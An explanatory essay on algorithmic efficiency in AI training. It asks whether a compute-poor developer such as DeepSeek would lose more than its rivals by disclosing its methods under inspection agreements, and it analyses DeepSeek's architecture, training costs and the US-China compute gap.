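# Algorithmic efficiency as a trailing AI developer's secret, and what disclosure would cost it

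## What is algorithmic efficiency, and why would disclosing it matter?

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability an AI developer's methods get from a given amount of computation. Two companies with identical chips can produce models of quite different strength because one has a better network design, cleaner data, or a less wasteful training procedure. A company that cannot get as many chips as its rivals can partly make up for the shortfall with better methods.

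Methods differ from chips because a rival that learns of a method can use it too, and the original owner cannot take it back. This is a problem for proposals to have regulators or international inspectors look inside AI companies. If a developer with fewer chips has kept up through better training methods and must show how it trains, a developer with more chips can copy what it sees and still have more chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a current example of a developer with such methods to lose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites public reports that DeepSeek's models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute.

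The trailing developer here is the side with less compute and weaker models than the leader.

### One unit for chips and methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

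Methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure their benefit in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sets out the procedure. Researchers train two models with the same amount of compute, one with the new method and one without, and measure the performance of each. They then estimate how much compute the model without the method would have needed to reach the better score. The ratio of that amount to the compute actually used is the method's compute-equivalent gain. If the gain is 3, a model trained with the method performs as well as one trained without it on three times the compute.

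Efficiency gains are hard to measure precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading general-purpose models, brought about a sevenfold gain in efficiency over earlier designs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from its methods. For example, 10 units of physical compute used with methods that give a gain of 3 equal 30 units of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this to owning a larger fleet of hardware. It multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending on chips and 3 for better algorithms, which gives a combined yearly growth factor of a little over 11.

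Distillation, the common technique of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits badly into this accounting. It can look very efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* recounts that DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its parent model's abilities for 3% of the parent's training compute. But the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Distillation also gives a developer no obvious way past the best model it can learn from. So when a trailing developer gets a strong model out of little compute, we can't tell from the low figure alone whether it invented a more efficient method or drew on a stronger model.

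### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It comes from Ho and his co-authors, who collected test results for 231 language models. They started from a known regularity, a scaling law, in which a model's prediction error L falls as its parameters N and its training data D grow:

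L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The other letters are constants, which researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues added time to this law. They assumed that each parameter and token counts for more every year, so that N and D effectively grow at a steady rate, and estimated the rate that best fit the models in their collection. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded to "threefold a year", with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

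The figure is still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it alongside a nine-month halving time for image classification. Researchers disagree about what the figure means.

Estimates of the annual efficiency gain vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, including refinements that developers apply after the main training run. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, now guesses about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed.

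The disagreement about causes matters more for disclosure. Much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and the 2024 study cannot separate the two. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the rest may depend on the scale at which a developer trains.

The 2024 estimate also assumes that methods improve only with time, so that all laboratories, leading or trailing, have equally good methods in a given year. Ho has since called this assumption "clearly false", and reports a criticism that correcting for it could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. Whatever the true rate is, it describes the field as a whole and does not measure the gap between two particular developers. A trailing developer could get the entire threefold improvement every year by reading published papers,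 without having a single private method (a technique that one developer uses and its rival does not have).

### Chips are visible and methods are not

Outsiders can estimate a rival's chips fairly well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellite images also reveal large sites, because they show the huge chillers that keep the equipment from overheating (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Epoch AI's November 2026 entry *Huawei Horinger* puts a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and facts about the available chips.

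The count shows who owns the chips, but not where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Still, a government can find out without its rival's help whether that rival has three times as many chips as it does or a third as many.

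Nothing comparable exists for methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a laboratory's know-how is held in code, internal documents, chat messages and the heads of its staff. Some of the most valuable ideas are easy to leak because they are short enough to pass on in a phone call. Outsiders can infer some of this know-how from products. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, for example, everyone knows that such a model is possible. But a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, so an overseer has to learn about a developer's methods from the developer or from someone inside it.

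### Why an agreement might demand disclosure

Most proposals to limit AI development rely on chips because chips can be counted. They typically set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which an agreement or law imposes a duty or a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses one such regime, in which states would prohibit training runs above the threshold and monitor the large data centres where such runs could happen.

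A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the parties ban runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because they fear what a model trained with that much compute could do. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a legal run of about 10²⁵ FLOP will produce an equally capable model two years later. If they become sixty times as efficient each year, the run will need less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.03% of the threshold. Barnett concludes that the parties must keep lowering the threshold, and that a dangerous model will eventually be trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. His regime therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and he suggests that inspectors might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

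So the parties have several reasons to ask about methods. They need to know how much a developer can do below a threshold to tell what it permits, and they need some view of the research to enforce a limit on it. They may also want proof that a training run was what its owner declared. For this, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose among other things that a verifier repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it.

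These demands come in two broad forms. Model disclosure gives others a model's weights, its architecture or the chance to test it. Some developers voluntarily go further and release open weights, which anyone can download, but they usually don't release the training data or the full training code. Training disclosure gives others information about how the developer made the model: the compute, data, code, settings or logs.

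There is a precedent for a weaker party being reluctant to open up first. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for atomic energy that would have let inspectors into Soviet territory before the United States gave up its bombs.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of training compute and a trailing developer has 30, but the trailing developer has private methods that make its compute three times as effective. Its effective compute is then 90, close to the leader's 100. If it has to disclose those methods and the leader adopts them with the same gain, the leader's effective compute rises to 300. The trailing developer's models are as good as before, but its effective compute has fallen from 90% of the leader's to 30%.

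Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that an efficiency gain lets small developers reach a level of capability they could not afford before, and also raises what the largest developers can reach with their existing budgets. They add that even a small lead may bring outsized rewards where models compete head to head. A trailing developer might therefore refuse to disclose an efficiency gain even if disclosure would make its own models no worse.

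Spelled out, the case that disclosure harms the weaker side more has five premises:

1. The trailing developer has methods that offset its hardware deficit.
2. The leader lacks those methods.
3. Disclosure would reveal them.
4. The leader could use them at least as well.
5. The leader's own disclosure would not repay the loss.

The argument needs all five of these to be true, and none obviously is, so later sections test each one. The trailing developer may have little to hide if its efficiency comes from published work or from distilling the leader's models. The leader may have found the same tricks independently. An inspection might expose a model's weights but leave most of the training recipe unseen. The value of disclosure also depends on transferability, meaning how well a method works on another developer's hardware, scale and models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that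 a training recipe is useful only to an organisation with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A leader presumably has all of those, but a method designed around a shortage of chips may be less useful to a company without that shortage.

Much of the argument depends on the fifth premise. Suppose the leader also has private methods, with a gain of 5. Before disclosure, the leader's effective compute is 500 and the trailing developer's is 90, or 18% as much. If both sides disclose, and if the gains multiply and transfer in full, each has a gain of 15 and the totals become 1,500 and 450. The trailing developer now has 30% as much as the leader, which is the ratio of their physical compute. On these assumptions, mutual disclosure always makes the ratio of effective compute equal to the ratio of physical compute. It worsens the trailing developer's relative position only if its private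 methods were worth more than the leader's.

The combined gain from several improvements can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements in small models, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. A developer that already has good methods, whether leading or trailing, may therefore benefit less from its rival's methods than their measured gain suggests.

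## What did DeepSeek do with fewer chips?

The first premise is that a trailing developer has methods that offset its shortage of chips. DeepSeek is a useful case because it describes its methods in long technical reports. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses many of these methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and finished the main training run in less than two months.

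DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with American export rules. It does the arithmetic of AI training much as an H100 does, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of that link as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. The paper also reports that DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that regulatory constraints kept the number to just over 2,000.

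"Efficiency" here covers several kinds of savings. Some of DeepSeek's methods reduce the arithmetic that training takes, some do the same arithmetic in fewer chip-hours, and some make the finished model cheaper to run.

### Running a small part of the model

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

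V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers:

1. A small component, the router, computes a score for each of 256 experts. The score measures how well the expert matches the token.
2. The layer runs the eight experts with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that processes every token.
3. The layer adds up the outputs, weighting those of the eight chosen experts by their scores.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on any one token. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token in training, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. V3 thus needed about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic per token. This comparison covers only dense models, so it doesn't show whether the leading American companies had mixtures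 of experts as good as DeepSeek's.

The design wastes chips if the router sends most tokens to a few popular experts, because the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered that number by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underloaded ones. The adjusted scores determine only which experts run. The original scores still set the weight of each expert's output, so the balancing interferes less with what the model learns.

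Mixture-of-experts reduces arithmetic but not memory, since the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens then had to travel between servers to reach their experts, and the slow links delayed them.

### Keeping the chips busy

In V3's training, moving tokens between servers took about as long as computing with them. Chips that did these steps one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

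DeepSeek first cut the traffic between servers. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the token would then have to cross the network eight times. V3 limits each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once to each of those servers, then reaches the right chips over the server's internal links, which are about four times as fast as the network even on the H800.

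DeepSeek then used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap the remaining traffic with computation. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. DualPipe splits both into short pieces: attention, sending tokens to experts, expert computation, and collecting the results. It pairs forward pieces from one batch of text with backward pieces from another, so that the chips can process one batch while data from the other is in transit. If the overlap is complete, a job that is half computation and half traffic takes about half the time. DualPipe required DeepSeek to keep two copies of the model's parameters in memory and reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for handling traffic.

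DeepSeek also used fewer bits per number. Developers commonly train models in BF16, a 16-bit format, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for V3 in FP8, an 8-bit format. That halves the memory each number takes and, in theory, doubles the speed of calculation. However, eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can cause all the others to be rounded coarsely.

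DeepSeek solved this by rescaling numbers in small groups. Each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of weights gets its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. A second problem was that the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

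To check that this did no harm, DeepSeek trained two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each and compared FP8 with BF16. The difference in prediction error stayed below 0.25%, which the company considers within the normal randomness of training.

DualPipe and FP8 increase the physical compute a developer gets from its hardware. They don't remove any operations from the training run, so their compute-equivalent gain is zero by a strict count of FLOP. But if a company with 2,048 chips used such methods to finish a four-month run in two months, it would gain as much as if it had bought another 2,048 chips. A rival who only counts chips will therefore underestimate what the developer can do.

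### Making the finished model cheaper to run

When a model generates text, it stores some results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory long before the chip runs out of computing power.

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, lets V3 store about 57 times fewer numbers per token than ordinary attention would. V3's attention step has 128 parallel parts, or heads. With ordinary attention, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so every token would take up 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers in each layer. DeepSeek's method stores 576: one vector of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads, and another 64 numbers that record the token's position.

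Across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the 70 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. They give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for the Qwen model, so V3 needed about a seventh as much memory per token as Llama and a fifth as much as Qwen. Both of those models already let several heads share keys and values, so the factor of 57, which assumes no sharing, doesn't apply to them.

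DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time. When generating text, the model can predict the second token with little computation and check it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of these predictions were right, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

These savings come when the model is used, and the main training run still takes roughly as much arithmetic as before. But developers now improve models by having them generate many answers and learn from the results, so a model that generates text cheaply is also cheaper to train this way.

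### Learning from groups of answers

DeepSeek used that kind of training, reinforcement learning, to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model attempts a question, a program marks the attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To judge whether a score is good or bad for a given question, developers need a baseline. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, the critic, to predict one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer with the group's average. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

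Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives four answers and two are right, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, within limits on how far a single update can move the model. If only one of the four is right, its advantage is about +1.7 and the wrong answers get about −0.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

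If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns essentially nothing from the group, although the developer has paid to generate it. The waste grows as the model improves. With groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a model that gets a question right 99% of the time will produce a group with no mistakes about 85% of the time. Developers can reduce the waste in each update by first collecting only groups with mixed results.

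For R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without human examples of reasoning, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### V4 and V4.1

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek's main aim was to make very long texts practical to process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2.

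Most of this comes from two forms of compressed attention, in alternating layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A cheap scoring step then ranks the merged entries, and the main attention step reads only the best 1,024.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the merged entries.

Ordinary attention compares a new token at the end of a million-token text with a million earlier ones. V4-Pro's sparse layers have 250,000 merged entries, and the main step reads 1,024 of them. The heavily compressed layers have about 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

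The 27% figure is for running the model on extremely long texts. It is also measured in FP8-equivalent operations, so some of the drop may come from lower-precision number formats rather than fewer operations. On short texts, attention takes little compute, and most of the arithmetic comes from the active parameters. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters than V3.2, so it probably needs more arithmetic per token on short texts. Compressed attention also saves compute in training, since DeepSeek trained V4 partly on long sequences, but the 27% figure does not measure that saving.

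Two other changes concern training. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running record of the token, and the next layer starts from that record. Hyper-connections, an earlier idea, replace the single record with several parallel ones, mixed in proportions learned during training. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable in deep models, because the mixing can amplify the signal at every layer. A 10% increase at each of 61 layers would enlarge the signal more than 300-fold.

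Manifold-constrained hyper-connections restrict how the records can mix. No mixing weight may be negative, and the weights in every row and every column must add up to 1. If two records hold 10 and 2, mixing them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and mixing alone can't make the signal explode, however many layers there are. V4 has four records. DeepSeek accepted the added time, which it put at 6.7% of a pipeline stage, to get a more capable model.

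The other change is the use of Muon as the optimizer, the procedure that turns error signals into new parameter values. The common choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter based on its own history. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. DeepSeek reports that the model improved faster with Muon and that training was more stable. DeepSeek did not invent Muon, and credits work that Jordan and others published in 2024 and later work by Liu and others.

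DeepSeek also wrote new code that combines computation with moving tokens to experts and back, and tested it on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. In general use, the code was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that did not combine the two, and it was up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered. With the new design, DeepSeek dropped V3's limit of four servers per token, so at least one of its workarounds for the H800's slow links lasted only one generation of models.

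V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. Only the lower half of the layers process the full prompt. Several layers also share one cache, which stores its main entries as 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. In V3 it took up 70,272 bytes per token, about 79 times as much as in V4.1-Flash.

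DeepSeek describes the V4.1-Flash base model, before refinement, as fully on par with its predecessors, but its own results are mixed. V4-Pro scores higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks, five of them by a point or less, and leads 55.2 to 42.3 on a test of factual knowledge. V4.1-Flash scores higher on both coding tests and is better at predicting text from DeepSeek's internal documents and code.

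DeepSeek credits better data for part of the base model's improvement. For the refinement stage, it says it introduced no new algorithms and attributes essentially all of the gains to larger, more varied and more reliably checkable practice tasks. A rival could not get those tasks from the equations in DeepSeek's papers.

### How much compute the models took

The previous section's estimate of six operations per parameter per token works for mixture-of-experts models if it includes only the active parameters. For V4.1-Flash the right figure is 16 billion, because every training token passes through the whole stack of layers.

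| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These figures are too low, even for the main run. The formula leaves out the attention step's comparisons between tokens. For V3 it gives 222 billion operations per token. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion, which would put the run at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap may be wider for the later models, which trained on longer texts. The formula also leaves out computation that the chips repeat to save memory, and any work lost when training is rolled back to an earlier point. V3 needed no rollbacks, but V4 had sudden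 jumps in its error, which DeepSeek addressed partly with short rollbacks.

The table also omits everything outside the main run, including preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning and teacher models. For V4, the omitted work includes DeepSeek's training of more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and their distillation into one model.

With those reservations, the table gives some idea of DeepSeek's progress. V4-Flash used about a quarter less compute than V3, and its base model beats the V3.2 base model, which is the same size as V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. V4.1-Flash performs nearly as well as V4-Pro with about 45% of the compute. If the two were equally good, that would be a compute-equivalent gain of 2.2 in five months. But V4-Pro still leads on most benchmarks, so the real gain in general ability is probably smaller. Both comparisons combine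 the effects of better architecture and better data.

The comparison with the leaders is less precise, because nobody outside those companies knows exactly how much compute their best models used. V4-Pro's main run used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have probably exceeded. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, was about three to six months behind the best models on reasoning benchmarks. Being a few months behind on perhaps a tenth of the compute is decent evidence for the first premise, that something was making up for the missing chips. It is much weaker evidence of a private method, since better data or distillation could also explain it.

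### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the cost of V3, often given as $5.6 million. It comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which lists 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for refining it afterwards. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

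So the figure is what the final training run would cost at market rental rates for the chips. It does not cover all of V3's development, and DeepSeek never claimed it did. The report states directly below the calculation that the amount excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the additional training for R1, which came later.

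The excluded experiments used substantial compute. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek's routine is to test each technique thoroughly on small models, tune it a little at large scale, and then put everything into a single full run. The FP8 trial alone included a model of about 230 billion parameters. If that model had 21 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V2, and the company trained it once on a trillion tokens in each number format, the trial took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 8% of the compute used for V3's main run.

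DeepSeek's hardware costs are much larger than the $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run. At DeepSeek's own price of $2 an hour, renting 2,048 chips for a full year would cost about $36 million, and the final run used them for only 57 days. The smallest installation that DeepSeek describes for running V3 has 352 chips, 32 for reading prompts and 320 for writing answers. Renting those for a year would cost about $6.2 million, more than the final training run. The V3 report doesn't give the company's total hardware spending, which would include every chip it bought for research, failed attempts and serving customers. The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another developer's final run, but comparing it with another company's whole budget for chips or research makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than the evidence shows.

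DeepSeek disclosed less about the chips and cost of training V4 than it had for V3. The V3 report has a cost table in its introduction and a section on the chips. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* has no such table, and the chapters on infrastructure and pre-training give neither the chip-hours nor the model of chip used for the main run, though they detail layer sizes, learning rates and batch sizes. The Huawei tests don't show which chip trained V4, because the speeds DeepSeek published for them are for running models and generating answers, which can be done on a different chip from the one used for training. Converting the estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a number of chips or a sum of money therefore requires guessing at the hardware and how well DeepSeek used it.

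## Do trailing developers have better methods than the leaders?

DeepSeek's reports show that a developer with few chips can have good methods. Disclosure would hurt that developer only if its methods were better than the leader's, or at least different.

How much better the trailing developers' methods are depends on the size of the hardware gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. OpenAI's lead was larger. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American laboratories' advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The gap between the two countries is smaller than that between their AI companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),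 in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Spending plans suggest that the gap will grow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, testified to Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan, 2026).

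A trailing developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader's effective compute. Methods that both developers use leave the tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI applies this test to three ways of catching up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Of these, only invention gives the trailing developer a chance of overtaking the leader.

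### Does scarcity lead to better methods?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, an early response to DeepSeek's success, argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." A developer that cannot buy more chips has to look for ways to use less compute. Chan gives examples from several Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, developed a form of attention that needs less compute for very long texts and released a model that runs on 4-bit numbers. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. American companies work on low-precision formats too, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

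Epoch AI also argues that leaders may stick to recipes they trust because a company will hesitate to stake a large training run on an unproven design. V3's final run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times as large, would cost about $170 million at the same price per operation. But a leader can also afford many more gambles of V3's size. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, sees little of the boldness this argument predicts from trailing developers. At the conference eWeek covered, he said that Chinese laboratories are expert at getting the most from a few chips but lack the risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm.

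If scarcity redirects research, Chinese scientists' publications should reflect the change. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization" or "GPU-hours", and sorted the matching papers into six topics. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count, then compared the difference with that of the third quarter of 2022, the last before the United States restricted chip exports that October. After the restrictions, China's output rose relative to America's in several of these topics.

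This fits the scarcity argument but is weak support for it. The study counts papers and does not measure their share of each country's research. If Chinese AI research doubled in every field, the count of Chinese efficiency papers would double too, even with no shift toward efficiency. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research did grow quickly in this period. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the rise had already begun. ChatGPT, released less than two months after the controls, also changed research everywhere. The paper reports shifts in efficient fine-tuning, faster generation, compression and running models on small devices. These topics mostly concern adapting and running existing models, whereas the disclosure argument is mainly about training.

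Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied more open language-model code around major American policy announcements. Their copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. But the study assigned developers to a country by the hours they were active, so it counted everyone in Europe or India as Chinese or American.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the claim that export controls forced Chinese companies to become more efficient. It argues that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development, and that leading American companies also constantly optimize within fixed compute budgets. The leaders have a strong incentive to do so, because a method that saves 20% of training compute saves ten times as much money for a company that spends ten times as much on training.

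### Finding methods takes compute

The main reason to doubt that trailing developers invent better methods than the leaders is that research is expensive. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test ideas at several scales. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of this work three companies do. They took research compute spending from the stock-exchange filings of MiniMax and Z.ai and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the released models.

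| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $190 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $110 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on it as Z.ai and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. These ratios compare dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, but that is unlikely to change the comparison much. The leader's advantage is at least as large in experiments, where new methods come from, as in final runs.

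Chinese companies also have to serve their customers with the chips they have. Lin said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others were devoting large amounts of theirs to next-generation research.

Leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

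The record of major inventions supports the same conclusion. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models, which came from OpenAI, may be a rare case of a single innovation worth roughly a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that the inventors may not have needed much compute to have these ideas, but they worked at companies that had a lot of it. Some methods, including the transformer, also bring larger gains at larger scale, which favours whoever trains the largest models.

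Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO to researchers with excellent taste. It still concludes that trailing developers are unlikely to invent methods much faster than leaders, and that the opposite is more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly concludes that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence that China uses compute more efficiently.

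A laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's research budget can still find something the leader missed, and DeepSeek may well have done so. But such a laboratory is unlikely to do this often enough to offset a tenfold gap.

### Copying the leaders

A developer can also do less research by copying, sometimes without knowing the details, because researchers who know that something is possible know where to look. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as much, but calls that figure speculative.

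Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A company that learned every detail of a new model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. The copier also has to find out what works. If it could skip most of that research, it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Without the video model Hailuo, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%, though this is probably too low because it still counts the research that went into Hailuo.

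Leaders and trailing developers also copy each other. Leaders read the academic literature and hire people from poorer laboratories. A trailing developer that publishes its methods is particularly easy to copy.

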